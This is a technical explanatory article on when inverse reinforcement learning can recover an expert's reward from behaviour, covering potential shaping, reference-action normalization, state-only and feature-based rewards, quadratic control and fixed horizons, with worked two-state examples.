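$$r(s,a)-r(s,b)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(b\mid s)}-\gamma\sum_{s'}\big(T(s'\mid s,a)-T(s'\mid s,b)\big)v(s').$$

If both actions lead to the same places with the same probabilities, the last term vanishes and the observer learns the difference in reward exactly. Someone who pays for the same coffee by card 73% of the time and in cash 27% of the time gets about 1 more unit of reward from using the card than from using cash, whatever $v$ is. When the actions lead to different places, the comparison mixes the expert's immediate reward for each action with its preferences over future states. Cao and colleagues attribute the whole ambiguity to this mixing.

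Because of the logarithm, small errors in a rare action's estimated probability can cause large errors in its inferred reward. If an action's true probability is 1 in 1,000 and the estimate from a short record is 2 in 1,000, the inferred reward is off by $\lambda\log2\approx0.69\lambda$, the same error as mistaking 25% for 50%. An action that never appears in the record would get a reward of minus infinity.

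### Two states, worked through

In the earlier example with states A and B, the actions stay and move always work. Let $\gamma=0.5$ and $\lambda=1$, and suppose the expert stays in A with probability 0.8 and in B with probability 0.5. Four rewards are unknown and the policy supplies two numbers, so $v(A)$ and $v(B)$ are free. The table gives the rewards for two choices of $v$.

| Reward | $v(A)$ | $v(B)$ | Stay in A | Move from A | Stay in B | Move from B |
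|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 0 | 0 | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Far-sighted | 2 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.39 | −0.69 | −1.69 |

For example, the far-sighted reward for moving out of B is $\log0.5-0.5\times2+0=-1.69$.

To stay in A with probability 0.8, the expert must value staying $\log4\approx1.39$ more than moving. Under the short-sighted reward, this difference is entirely in the immediate reward, which is −0.22 for staying and −1.61 for moving. Under the far-sighted reward, the immediate reward for staying is only 0.39 higher, and the other 1.00 comes from being in A at the next step, which has a value of 2, discounted by half. In B, the far-sighted expert gets 1.00 less immediate reward for moving to A than for staying, which exactly cancels the discounted value of being in A, so it moves half the time.

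Subtracting the short-sighted reward from the far-sighted one leaves 1 for staying in A, 2 for moving from A, 0 for staying in B and −1 for moving from B. If an agent received only this difference, its choices would not affect its total discounted reward, because every path that starts in A is worth 2 and every path that starts in B is worth 0. For example, staying in A forever is worth $1+0.5+0.25+\dots=2$, and moving to B and remaining there is also worth 2. The difference is a case of potential shaping, so adding it to the reward does not change the expert's behaviour.

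Now suppose that someone locks the door out of A, so that both actions there lead back to A. Only the immediate rewards then affect the expert's choice in A. An observer who had inferred the short-sighted reward would predict that the expert chooses "stay" with probability 0.80. With the far-sighted reward, the prediction is $e^{0.78}/(e^{0.78}+e^{0.39})\approx0.60$. If A is worth 2.77 more than B, the prediction is 0.50, and if it is worth 10 more, about 0.03. Every probability strictly between 0 and 1 belongs to some compatible reward, so watching the expert before the change does not narrow down the probability that it chooses "stay" afterwards.

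Cao and colleagues checked the ambiguity numerically with 10 states, 5 actions, $\gamma=0.95$, $\lambda=1$, and a randomly generated reward and transition law. They gave the algorithm the exact policy and transition probabilities, and it adjusted a reward and a value function until together they reproduced the policy. From six random starting points the mismatch fell close to zero, and the recovered policy differed from the true one only in the fourth decimal place, but the recovered reward was wrong. The algorithm had 60 numbers to adjust (50 rewards and 10 values) and only 50 probabilities to match, so it could stop anywhere in a ten-dimensional set of perfect solutions.

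### The short-sighted reward and maximum-entropy methods

Setting $v=0$ gives $r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)$, which *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) calls the myopic reward. Its rewards are all negative, and in each state they cancel the bonus for randomness on average. In state A, the expert's average immediate reward is $0.8\times(-0.22)+0.2\times(-1.61)\approx-0.50$, and the entropy of its choice there adds back 0.50. Every state is therefore worth 0, so an expert with this reward has no reason to look ahead and would behave the same way if $\gamma$ were zero.

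The cancellation involves only $\pi$, so it holds for any transition probabilities. An expert with the myopic reward would behave the same way in every environment with the same states and actions, which is why the prediction after the door was locked was still 0.80. An observer who infers the myopic reward and uses it in a new environment is therefore copying the old policy, so the usual argument for preferring IRL to copying does not apply.

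Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour turn this into an exact equivalence for tasks of fixed length. They prove that two ways of imitating an expert have the same solutions, both with unlimited data and on any finite dataset. The first is to choose, from some class of policies, the one that makes the recorded actions most likely. The second is to run IRL over the myopic rewards of those policies, looking for the reward under which the expert falls least short of the best achievable total.

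Several well-known methods have a connection to this reward. The maximum-entropy approach that Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008 assigns a probability to each whole trajectory:

$$P(s_0,a_0,s_1,a_1,\dots)\ \propto\ \rho(s_0)\prod_t T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,e^{r(s_t,a_t)},$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of starting states. Cao and colleagues compare this with the trajectories of an entropy-regularized expert, whose probabilities contain $\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$ where this formula has $e^{r(s_t,a_t)}$. Matching them step by step amounts to assuming that $\lambda=1$ and that the value function is the same in every state. They conclude that many IRL methods tacitly assume a myopic expert. Kang makes the same point: an expert who plans ahead weighs the immediate reward together with what it expects to follow, whereas the trajectory formula adds up one-step scores.

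The formula does not always force the short-sighted reading. If every action has a certain outcome and the task has a fixed length, weighting whole trajectories by $e^{\text{total reward}}$ gives exactly the behaviour of an entropy-regularized expert, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge, so a far-sighted reward fits as well as the myopic one. The two models differ when outcomes are random. Suppose that a lottery ticket wins one time in a hundred and that winning is worth 5. The trajectory formula gives the winning path a weight of $0.01\times e^5\approx1.48$ and the losing path a weight of 0.99, so ticket holders win 60% of the time. An entropy-regularized expert can influence only its own choices, so its tickets still win 1% of the time. Ziebart and colleagues later corrected the trajectory formula with maximum *causal* entropy, which makes the model identical to the entropy-regularized expert,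 with the same ambiguity.

Cao and colleagues also adapted guided cost learning to account for random transitions and let the reward vary over time. The original method, published by Finn and colleagues in 2016, fits the trajectory model with neural networks. In the adapted version, the best fit is again the myopic reward, $Q(s,a)-v(s)$, which equals the true reward only if at each moment all states are equally valuable to the expert. Cao and colleagues warn that such results are not guaranteed to carry over to agents facing different transition probabilities.

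Adversarial IRL, introduced by Fu and colleagues in 2017, arrives at the same quantity by training a classifier to tell the expert's transitions from those of a learner, while the learner trains to fool the classifier. Kang shows that if training succeeds completely, the classifier does no better than chance and its score for each action is $\log\pi(a\mid s)$. An observer could get that number by counting the expert's choices. The method aims to split the score into a transferable reward and a potential, which requires further assumptions about the reward.

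### Continuous states and states no one visits

Theorem 1 assumes finitely many states and actions, but a car's position and steering angle vary continuously. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the result to very general state and action spaces, for tasks with a fixed number of steps and bounded rewards that may change from step to step. The free number per state becomes a free function of the state at each step.

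The theorem also shows that the set of compatible rewards depends on what the observer knows. If the observer knows the expert's policy in every state, the compatible rewards differ only by potential shaping, as in the finite case. If the observer knows only the distribution of the expert's trajectories, the rewards can also differ arbitrarily on any set of state-action pairs that the expert has zero probability of visiting. In a continuous space, for example, a car may have zero probability of being exactly 30 metres from a junction. The observer could not then detect a change to the reward at that one distance, but could detect a change across the whole range from 29 to 31 metres.

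Noise helps here too. A perfect expert may choose never to visit a state, whereas an entropy-regularized expert eventually tries every action in every state it can reach. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that all such experts visit the same state-action pairs, whatever their rewards. An observer who knows the dynamics and the starting distribution can therefore list in advance the pairs that the data will not cover. Suppose the example had a third state C that could not be reached from A or B. The data would be the same whether the reward in C were a million or minus a million, so if C later became reachable, the observer could not predict whether the expert would go there.

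Even a state the expert visits can have an entirely free reward. Suppose the expert starts in a lobby, goes from there to A or B, and never returns. Cao and colleagues point out that one can add any constant to all the rewards in the lobby without changing the policy. The constant changes the lobby's value, but the expert never has to choose whether to go back there.

The 2026 paper gives a test for whether a change to the reward would be visible. The change is invisible if, with the change as the whole reward and no bonus for randomness, no action the expert takes would be better or worse than its average choice in that state. The difference between the short-sighted and far-sighted rewards met this condition in the example above, where every path from A added up to 2.

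The test is especially practical when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, comfort and distance to other cars, and the observer wants the weights. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the combinations of weights that cannot be identified from behaviour are the same whatever the true weights are. One can therefore find them before collecting any data, by computing them for an expert with zero reward who acts purely at random. If there are none, they show that the squared error in the estimated weights shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of recorded trajectories. Their error measure counts errors more heavily in the combinations that affect behaviour most, so it can be small even when the estimated weight of a feature that barely influences the expert is far off.

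The extension requires bounded rewards, so it excludes the classic control problem in which the penalty grows with the square of the distance from a target and the distance has no limit. Cao and colleagues treat a one-dimensional version separately, with random disturbances and an entropy-regularized controller. Even when the observer knows that the reward is quadratic, $v$ can be any quadratic function, which leaves three free numbers, one of which only adds a constant to the reward.

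### Another kind of noise

A Boltzmann-rational expert chooses actions noisily but, unlike an entropy-regularized expert, doesn't value randomness. Its $Q$ is the ordinary optimal one, so it rates each action as if it would behave perfectly afterwards. According to Skalse and Abate, earlier work on ambiguity had dealt only with perfect and entropy-regularized experts.

The algebra of Theorem 1 adapts easily. For a Boltzmann-rational expert, $v(s)$ is the largest $Q(s,a)$ in the state, so the favourite action has a gap of zero and the others fall short of it by $\lambda$ times the log ratio of the probabilities. This gives

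$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\max_b\pi(b\mid s)}-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')+v(s).$$

Each $v$ again gives exactly one reward, so there is still one free number per state. The set of possible rewards has the same shape as before but is shifted. In the two-state example with $v=0$, the rewards are now 0 for staying in A, −1.39 for moving from A and 0 for both actions in B. For the entropy-regularized expert, they were −0.22, −1.61 and −0.69.

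In this example, no reward is compatible with both models, whatever the choice of $v$. An entropy-regularized expert gets a randomness bonus of $\log2\approx0.69$ in B from having two equally good options, so the reward there must be lower to explain why it doesn't choose B more often. A Boltzmann-rational expert gets no such bonus. With the Boltzmann rewards above, an entropy-regularized expert would stay in A 75% of the time and in B 57% of the time, instead of the observed 80% and 50%. The two models do have the same set of compatible rewards when the expert's most likely action has the same probability in every state, because the correction is then the same number everywhere.

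Behaviour in one environment cannot show which model is right, since each formula produces a reward for any policy that gives every action positive probability. The observer needs other information to choose between them, and both models may well be wrong. Skalse and Abate note that human data differ observably from data simulated under the standard assumptions.

### If the randomness weight is unknown

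Theorem 1 takes $\lambda$ as given. If $\lambda$ is unknown, the observer can't determine the scale of the reward. Multiplying the reward, the value function and $\lambda$ by 2 leaves every ratio $Q/\lambda$ unchanged, so the policy is the same. In the two-state example with $\lambda=2$, the myopic rewards would be −0.45 and −3.22 in A and −1.39 for both actions in B. The observer can't tell an expert with strong preferences and a lot of noise from one with mild preferences and little noise, so the compatible set has one more free number, $|S|+1$ in all.

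The expert's behaviour depends only on $r/\lambda$ in any environment, so an observer who assumes the wrong $\lambda$ and keeps to it will make the same predictions about that expert as one who assumes the right one. The error matters when the inferred reward is used for other purposes. Suppose that the woman on the walk home has $\lambda=1$ and her reward for Mill Street is 1 higher than for Park Street, but an observer who assumes $\lambda=4$ infers a difference of 4. A robot that walks for her with $\lambda=1$ and uses this inferred reward will take Mill Street 98% of the time, whereas she takes it 73% of the time. The same problem arises if one wants to compare two people's preferences or add the inferred reward to a cost measured in money.

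A single fact in known units can restore the scale. Suppose two tickets for the same train differ only in that one costs a euro more, and a traveller buys the cheaper one 73% of the time. Both actions lead to the same future, so $\lambda\log(0.73/0.27)$ must equal one euro, which makes $\lambda$ about one euro. Amin and Singh observe a perfect expert in several well-chosen environments and recover a state-only reward up to scale and an added constant. Cao and colleagues remark that the scale is naturally missing because that work uses no entropy regularization. A perfect expert's choices contain no noise against which to measure the strength of its preferences.

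## Restricting the reward so that it becomes unique

An entropy-regularized expert's policy determines the reward except for one number per state, and most researchers fix those numbers by assuming something about the reward. Economists usually assume that they know the reward for one action in each state. Machine-learning researchers often assume that the reward depends only on the state, or that it is a weighted sum of known features. Control engineers assume that it is quadratic. With one expert in one environment, any of these assumptions can narrow the compatible rewards to one, or close to it, but only some of the assumptions can be tested against the expert's behaviour.

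### A reference action with a known reward

Suppose the observer knows that some action $a_0$, such as doing nothing, has a reward of 0 in every state. Putting $r(s,a_0)=0$ into the formula of Theorem 1 gives one linear equation per state, and together these equations determine the value function:

$$v=-\lambda\,(I-\gamma T_{a_0})^{-1}\log\pi(a_0\mid\cdot).$$

Exactly one such $v$ exists, and Theorem 1 then gives the rewards for all the other actions. Kang, who calls $a_0$ the anchor action, credits this result to Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 paper too.

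The formula sums the discounted values of $-\lambda\log\pi(a_0\mid s)$ along the path of someone who always takes the reference action $a_0$. Always taking $a_0$ earns no reward, so the sum measures how much the expert gains from having other options. If the expert rarely takes $a_0$ in a state, the other options there must be good, and the state is worth more. To find $v$, the observer needs only the transition probabilities of $a_0$ and how often the expert chooses it in each state.

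In the two-state example ($\gamma=0.5$, $\lambda=1$), the expert stays in A with probability 0.8 and in B with probability 0.5. If staying is the reference action, then $v(A)=0.45$ and $v(B)=1.39$, and moving has a reward of −1.86 in A and 0.47 in B. The observer concludes that B is more valuable than A, and that the expert moves from B to A half the time only because the move itself is rewarded.

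But why should staying be the action with a reward of 0? One could equally choose moving, or require the two rewards in each state to sum to zero. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) treats all of these as cases of one condition, in which the observer knows some weighted average of the rewards in each state:

$$\sum_a\nu(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)=g(s).$$

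Here $\nu$ is a fixed set of weights and $g$ is a known function. Putting all the weight on one action makes it the reference action, and equal weights with $g=0$ give the sum-to-zero rule. Each version produces exactly one reward, and all of these rewards reproduce the expert's policy exactly. The last column of the table shows what each reward predicts if someone locks the door out of A, so that both actions there lead back to A.

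| Assumption | Stay in A | Move from A | Stay in B | Move from B | Chooses "stay" in A, door locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying is worth 0 | 0 | −1.86 | 0 | 0.47 | 86% |
| Moving is worth 0 | 1.08 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 75% |
| Rewards in each state sum to 0 | 0.64 | −0.64 | 0.06 | −0.06 | 78% |

The predictions differ because the assumption involves a comparison between states as well as between actions. In a single choice between tea and coffee, only the difference in reward matters, so we can set coffee to 0 without losing anything. In a sequence of choices, the level of the rewards in each state matters too. Adding 1 to both rewards in A makes the expert stay in A more often and move there from B more often. Setting the reward for staying to 0 in both states therefore assumes that the expert enjoys staying in A exactly as much as staying in B, which may be false.

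Kang describes the assumption as a normalization rather than a restriction, because it does not limit the preferences that the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong reference reward still fits the policy perfectly but can give wrong predictions once the dynamics change. Kang is right about behaviour in the original environment, but people usually want to use the reward in other environments, where Rawat and Rust's warning matters more. *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (2026) makes the point formally. If a prediction changes with the normalization, the data do not identify it, and according to the paper, reporting it as identified is ill-posed.

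Some predictions do not depend on the normalization. Any two compatible rewards differ by potential shaping under the old transition probabilities. If a policy-maker adds the same known bonus to both and leaves the dynamics alone, this difference does not change, so both rewards predict the same new behaviour. For example, if the expert gets an extra 1 for moving from B to A, all three rewards in the table predict that it will move from B 66% of the time instead of 50% and stay in A 74% of the time instead of 80%.

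The choice of restriction can matter in models of firms that enter and leave markets. Such a firm pays a cost to enter and a fixed cost in every period it operates, and it recovers a scrap value when it leaves. According to *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), empirical studies set one of these three amounts to zero because they cannot all be identified from the data. With $\gamma=0.95$, a firm that pays 10 to enter and recovers 4 on leaving behaves exactly like one that pays 6 to enter, recovers nothing and has a fixed cost 0.2 higher per period. An economist who assumes a scrap value of zero would infer the second firm's costs in both cases. This does not affect the forecast if the government gives every entrant a grant of 2, because both firms respond identically. But if the government refunds half the entry cost, the first firm gets 5 and the second gets 3, so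 the forecast depends on which costs are the true ones.

When several firms compete, even the effect of a fixed grant may not be identified, according to a 2017 result by Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues that the same survey cites. Rivals' choices affect each firm's best decision in much the same way as transition probabilities do, so a grant that changes the rivals' behaviour also changes the dynamics that each firm faces.

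Data on the expert's behaviour in one environment cannot refute the reference-action assumption. The assumption fixes exactly one number per state, which is what the policy leaves undetermined, so it is consistent with every policy that gives all actions positive probability. Evidence for or against it has to come from other sources. Kang's example is Rust's 1987 model of a manager who decides when to replace bus engines. The reference action is replacement, and the model specifies the cost of a new engine, which an invoice could confirm. In the more general version, the observer can measure $g(s)$ from separate data that include the actual rewards.

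Even a correct reference reward does not determine the discount factor. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) cites Magnac and Thesmar's finding that, without restrictions on preferences, choices alone cannot separate the discount factor from current rewards. In the example, an observer who assumed $\gamma=0$ and a reward of 0 for staying would infer rewards of −1.39 for moving from A and 0 for moving from B, which would fit the policy just as well.

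### Rewards that depend only on the state

If the reward depends only on the state, it is a function $R(s)$, as in Ng and Russell's original problem. With 100 states and 4 actions, this reduces the 400 unknown rewards to 100, while the policy still provides 300 independent probabilities. With more equations than unknowns, it's possible that no state-only reward explains the policy.

Cao and colleagues give the exact test in their Theorem 5. Choose any action $a_0$ as a point of comparison (its reward no longer has to be known). A state-only reward can explain the policy if and only if some function $v$ satisfies

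$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a_0\mid s)}=\gamma\sum_{s'}\big(T(s'\mid s,a)-T(s'\mid s,a_0)\big)\,v(s')\qquad\text{for all }s,a.$$

Actions in the same state now earn the same immediate reward, so the expert can prefer one action to another only because of where it leads. In the example with 100 states, at most 99 differences in value must account for 300 observed numbers, so the policy must satisfy at least 201 conditions.

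The two-state policy fails the test. In A, the expert prefers staying by $\log4\approx1.39$, which requires $v(A)-v(B)=2.77$, but in B it is indifferent between staying and moving, which requires $v(A)-v(B)=0$. From either state, one action leads to A and the other to B, so an expert who cared only about the destination would go to A equally often from both, but this expert goes to A 80% of the time from A and 50% from B.

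Suppose instead that the expert goes to A with probability 0.8 from either state. Both equations now give a value gap of 2.77, and the rewards satisfy $R(A)-R(B)=2.77$, so the observer has recovered the reward up to a constant.

With real data, the equations never hold exactly, because the observer estimates the probabilities from a finite record. Cao and colleagues suggest using the least-squares solution, which in a sense makes the reward depend as little as possible on the action. For the original policy, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5, this gives a value gap of 1.39 and a reward for staying that is 0.69 higher than the reward for moving in both states. This difference suggests that the state-only model is missing a penalty for moving. An expert who gains 1.16 for being in A and loses 0.69 every time it moves would behave exactly as observed.

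If this expert's true reward includes a penalty for moving, an observer who ignored the misfit would overestimate the reward for A relative to B. A state-only model fitted to a long record by maximum likelihood would give a difference of 1.83 instead of the true 1.16, because the fit counts some of the expert's reluctance to move as a preference for A. If the door out of A were locked, the model would predict that the expert chooses "stay" half the time, but an expert with a penalty of 0.69 for each attempt to move would choose it two-thirds of the time.

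Passing the test doesn't prove that the reward depends only on the state, either. Suppose someone gains 1.39 whenever they choose the action that leads to A, but doesn't care about being there. They also go to A 80% of the time from either state, so a state-only reward fits their behavior perfectly. With the door locked, they would still choose "stay" 80% of the time if the gain comes from the action itself, but the state-only reward predicts 50%.

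### When a state-only reward is unique

Even if the expert's reward depends only on the state, the dynamics may leave part of it unidentified. Suppose two value functions both solve the equations above, and let $w$ be their difference. Then, in each state, the expected value of $w$ at the next step is the same for every action. The reward is unique up to a constant exactly when only constant functions $w$ have this property. This result is Corollary 3 of Cao and colleagues, and an observer who knows $T$ can check the condition before seeing any behaviour.

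Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) gave an earlier and better-known condition in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where they wanted to learn rewards that would still work under new dynamics. They call two states linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. Their theorem is that if all states are linked, a state-only reward that reproduces the expert's behaviour equals the true one up to a constant. They also show that a learned reward must be state-only to be correct under all dynamics.

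When each action has only one possible outcome, two state-only rewards that produce the same policy differ by $\Phi(s)-\gamma\Phi(s')$ for every possible transition from $s$ to $s'$. This difference depends only on $s$, so $\Phi$ must have the same value at every state that can follow $s$. Chaining these equalities across states shows that $\Phi$ is the same everywhere.

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives simple environments that fail the condition. In one, the agent can only go from A to B and back. In another, it moves on a chequered grid and must go to a neighbouring cell at each step, so the colour of its cell always changes. Cells are then linked only to cells of the same colour. With $\gamma=0.9$, adding 9 to the reward of every white cell and subtracting 10 from every black one changes no decision, because the agent cannot choose which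 colour comes next. If the agent could also choose to stay in place, all the cells would be linked and the ambiguity would disappear.

The theorem does not hold when outcomes are random. Suppose a robot on the chequered grid has wheels that slip 10% of the time, leaving it where it was. Its next cell can now be of either colour, so all the cells are linked. But the wheels slip equally often whatever the robot tries to do, so it has no control over the colour. Adding 0.91 to the reward of every white cell and subtracting 0.81 from that of every black cell therefore leaves its behaviour unchanged. The definition depends only on which states could come next, not on whether the choice of action affects their probabilities.

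Cao and colleagues point out that Fu and colleagues do not state the role of actions precisely, and that on some readings their condition is not sufficient. In their counterexample, a single action can lead to any state. All the states are linked, but the expert never makes a choice, so its behavior gives no information about the reward. Their corrected version also requires that either every action has a certain outcome, or each state has as many actions with linearly independent next-state probabilities as it has possible next states. With this addition, a state-only reward is unique up to a constant exactly when all the states are linked. In the middle of the grid, the slipping robot has four actions but five possible next cells, so it does not meet the requirement.

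*f-IRL* (2020), a later method, relies on the original condition to claim recovery of the reward up to a constant under any dynamics, including stochastic ones. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes cases where the condition holds but the adversarial method cannot recover the reward, and it proposes a condition on the rank of a matrix instead.

Adversarial IRL has a further difficulty when transitions are random. Its classifier scores each observed transition as $g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$, where $g$ stands for the reward and $h$ for the value, so the score generally depends on the next state $s'$. If training succeeds completely, the score must equal $\log\pi(a\mid s)$, which does not depend on $s'$. Kang notes that the ideal solution may therefore not exist. A later variant solves this problem by replacing $h(s')$ with its average over next states, but the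 reward is still unique only if the dynamics meet a condition like the one in Corollary 3.

### Rewards built from known features

The state-only model failed in the two-state example because it had no place for a cost of moving. A more flexible model makes the reward a weighted sum of known features $\phi_k$, with weights $w_k$ for the observer to find:

$$r(s,a)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,\phi_k(s,a).$$

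Two sets of weights produce the same policy exactly when the rewards they give differ by potential shaping averaged over the next state. The weights are therefore unique if and only if no combination of the features, apart from the one with all weights zero, can be written as

$$v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\qquad\text{for every state and action.}$$

A feature that is the same everywhere always fails this test, because a constant has this form. The observer should leave it out.

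Checking the condition takes only linear algebra. With 100 states, 4 actions and $K$ features, there are 400 equations in $K+100$ unknowns, and the weights are unique if every solution has $w=0$. The weights cannot be unique if $K$ is more than 300, because the policy has only 300 independent probabilities. Rawat and Rust therefore require the reward to have fewer parameters than the policy has independent probabilities when the reward's functional form is known.

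Having few features doesn't guarantee a unique reward, though. Suppose a driver's reward has one feature for being on the motorway now and another for choosing an action that leads to being there at the next step. With $\gamma=0.9$, a driver who gains 1 for every step on the motorway behaves exactly like one who gains 0.9 for every choice that leads to it, because the first feature minus 0.9 times the second is a shaping term, with $v=1$ on the motorway and 0 elsewhere. A modeller could easily include both features, but the data determine only one combination of their weights.

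Features that come close to this situation also cause trouble, because a small error in the estimated policy can change the weights a great deal even though they are unique in theory. Cao and colleagues note more generally that, in practice, their uniqueness results also require the system of equations to be well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the data do not cause large errors in the solution.

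In the two-state example, a reward with one feature for being in A and another for moving has unique weights, 1.16 and −0.69, because no combination of the features is a shaping term. Replacing the second feature with one for choosing to stay in A also gives unique weights, −0.92 for being in A and 1.39 for choosing to stay there. Both models reproduce the policy exactly, but the weight on being in A is positive in the first and negative in the second. With the door locked, the first predicts that the expert chooses "stay" 67% of the time and the second predicts 80%.

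These two models fit perfectly because they have two weights to explain two numbers. A model with 5 features for 100 states and 4 actions would leave 295 conditions for the policy to satisfy, so a wrong list of features would usually produce a poor fit. The observer can check this by comparing the predicted choices with the observed ones, state by state. However, the check cannot detect an error if the true reward differs from the best one in the model only by a potential-shaping term, because the fit is then perfect even though the weights are wrong.

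### Quadratic rewards

The remaining restriction comes from control engineering, where states and actions are continuous. Suppose someone controls the temperature of a room, where $s$ is the number of degrees above the ideal temperature and $a$ is the change they make, with negative values for cooling. The next state is $s+a$ plus normally distributed noise. An entropy-regularized expert with a quadratic reward then chooses $a$ from a normal distribution whose mean varies linearly with $s$ and whose variance is constant. Cao and colleagues allow for more general dynamics, in which the temperature drifts and the noise grows with the state or the control.

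Their Theorem 6 lists all the quadratic rewards that fit a given policy of this kind. Take $\gamma=0.9$ and $\lambda=1$, and suppose the person on average corrects half of any deviation, with a variance of 0.5. The compatible quadratic rewards are

$$r(s,a)=-(a+0.5s)^2-\beta_2\big[0.9(s+a)^2-s^2\big]-\beta_1\big[0.9(s+a)-s\big]+\text{constant},$$

where $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ can be any numbers. (The theorem as printed has $\gamma+1$ as the coefficient of $s$ in the last bracket, but the equation in its proof gives $\gamma-1$, as here.)

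If $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are both zero, the reward is $-(a+0.5s)^2$, and the person simply likes following the rule of correcting half the deviation. With $\beta_1=0$ and $\beta_2=-0.56$, the reward is $-0.31s^2-0.5a^2$, so the person dislikes both discomfort and effort. With $\beta_1=1$, the reward gains the terms $0.1s-0.9a$, which fits someone who would like the room a little warmer but dislikes heating it.

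Engineers often assume separate penalties for deviation and effort, with no $sa$ term and no preference between heating and cooling. These two conditions fix $\beta_2$ and $\beta_1$, leaving $-0.31s^2-0.5a^2$ as the only possible reward. The choice of reward matters if the equipment changes. If the heating and cooling became twice as powerful, making the next state $s+2a$ plus noise, someone with this reward would on average choose $a=-0.37s$. Someone who likes following the rule would still choose $a=-0.5s$, which would now remove the whole deviation.

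The data can refute the quadratic assumption. A person who ignores any deviation below one degree does not respond linearly, so no quadratic reward explains their behaviour under these dynamics. But a linear response does not prove that the reward is quadratic, because non-quadratic value functions also give compatible rewards. Whether the reward is quadratic would matter at temperatures far from those where the person usually keeps the room.

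Assuming that the reward depends only on the temperature is much more restrictive. Cao and colleagues show that such a reward exists only if the response has one particular slope, which is −1 in this room, and that the reward is then unique. When the reward doesn't penalize effort, the best response on average is to remove the whole deviation at once, so a person who corrects only half of it must care about something besides the temperature. For someone who corrects all of it, with the same variance, the reward is $-1.11s^2$.

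The assumption of separate penalties is harder to refute, because some $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ always fit the observed behavior. Their signs can still cast doubt on it. If a person overcorrects, cooling the room by 1.2 degrees for every degree of excess heat, the only reward of this form that fits is $-1.57s^2+0.2a^2$, which rewards effort. An engineer who is sure that the person dislikes effort would have to drop either the separate penalties or another part of the model, such as the assumed discount factor or dynamics.

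## Fixed horizons and rewards that do not change over time

Besides limiting what the reward may depend on, one can assume that the reward for each action in each state stays the same over time and that the task ends after a known number of decisions. A taxi driver whose shift ends at six may refuse a long trip at ten to six that she would have accepted at noon. Her tastes have not changed, but less time remains to influence her choice. Choices at different times therefore reflect the same reward combined with different amounts of remaining time, so each time step gives a new equation for the reward.

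Suppose that the expert makes $T$ decisions, at times $t=0,\dots,T-1$, and then receives a known terminal reward $g(s)$ for the state in which it ends. Its policy $\pi_t$ and value function $v_t$ now depend on the time, and the formula of Theorem 1 holds at every step:

$$\lambda\log\pi_t(a\mid s)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v_{t+1}(s')-v_t(s),\qquad v_T=g.$$

If the reward could change over time, $v_t(s)$ could be chosen freely for every state at every step before the end. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies this harder case and reduces the ambiguity by assuming that the reward switches as rarely as possible or is built from a few shared features. With a constant reward, the same $r(s,a)$ must satisfy all $T$ equations.

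### What the last few decisions reveal

The earlier example has two states, A and B, with the actions stay and move, $\gamma=0.5$ and $\lambda=1$. Its short-sighted and far-sighted rewards produce the same policy when the task never ends. The table shows how often each expert stays when there is a deadline and no terminal reward.

| Decisions left | Short-sighted, in A | Short-sighted, in B | Far-sighted, in A | Far-sighted, in B |
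|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 60% | 73% |
| 2 | 80% | 50% | 77% | 54% |
| 3 | 80% | 50% | 80% | 51% |
| No deadline | 80% | 50% | 80% | 50% |

The last choice depends only on the immediate rewards, because no decisions follow it. The far-sighted expert's choices at that point show that the reward for staying is 0.39 higher than the reward for moving in A and 1.00 higher in B. One decision earlier, the log odds of staying in A are 1.22 instead of 0.39. The increase of 0.84 (before rounding) is the discounted difference in value between A and B, so at the last decision the value of A is 1.68 higher than that of B. The observer lacked this comparison between states, and it determines all four rewards up to an additive constant. The log odds of staying in B must fall by the same 0.84. The observer can use this to check whether any reward that stays the same over time fits the policy,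 since many policies that vary over time fit none.

Almost all of this information comes from the end of the task. With three decisions left, the two experts differ by less than one percentage point. Cao and colleagues also point out that the observer must watch many complete runs, because one long record is no longer enough.

An observer also has to know the terminal reward to tell the two experts apart. If the far-sighted expert receives 2 for ending in A and 0 for ending in B, it stays in A 80% of the time and in B 50% of the time at every step, just like the short-sighted expert with no terminal reward.

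### Actions with certain outcomes

Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when a deadline is enough if every action has a certain outcome. (This is a different team from the one that studied imperfect demonstrators.) Multiply the equation above by $\gamma^t$ and add it up along a path $s_0,a_0,s_1,a_1,\dots,s_T$. Each value cancels against the next, leaving

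$$\lambda\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\log\pi_t(a_t\mid s_t)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)+\gamma^T g(s_T)-v_0(s_0).$$

The observer knows the left-hand side and $g$, so it knows the total reward of every possible path up to $v_0(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Kim and colleagues call this weak identifiability. Strong identifiability means knowing the reward of every state-action pair up to a single constant.

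Recovering individual rewards from path totals means solving a system of linear equations. Each path gives one equation, whose coefficients count how often the path uses each state-action pair. With $\gamma=1$ and one starting state, the solution is unique when the rank of the count matrix equals the number of pairs.

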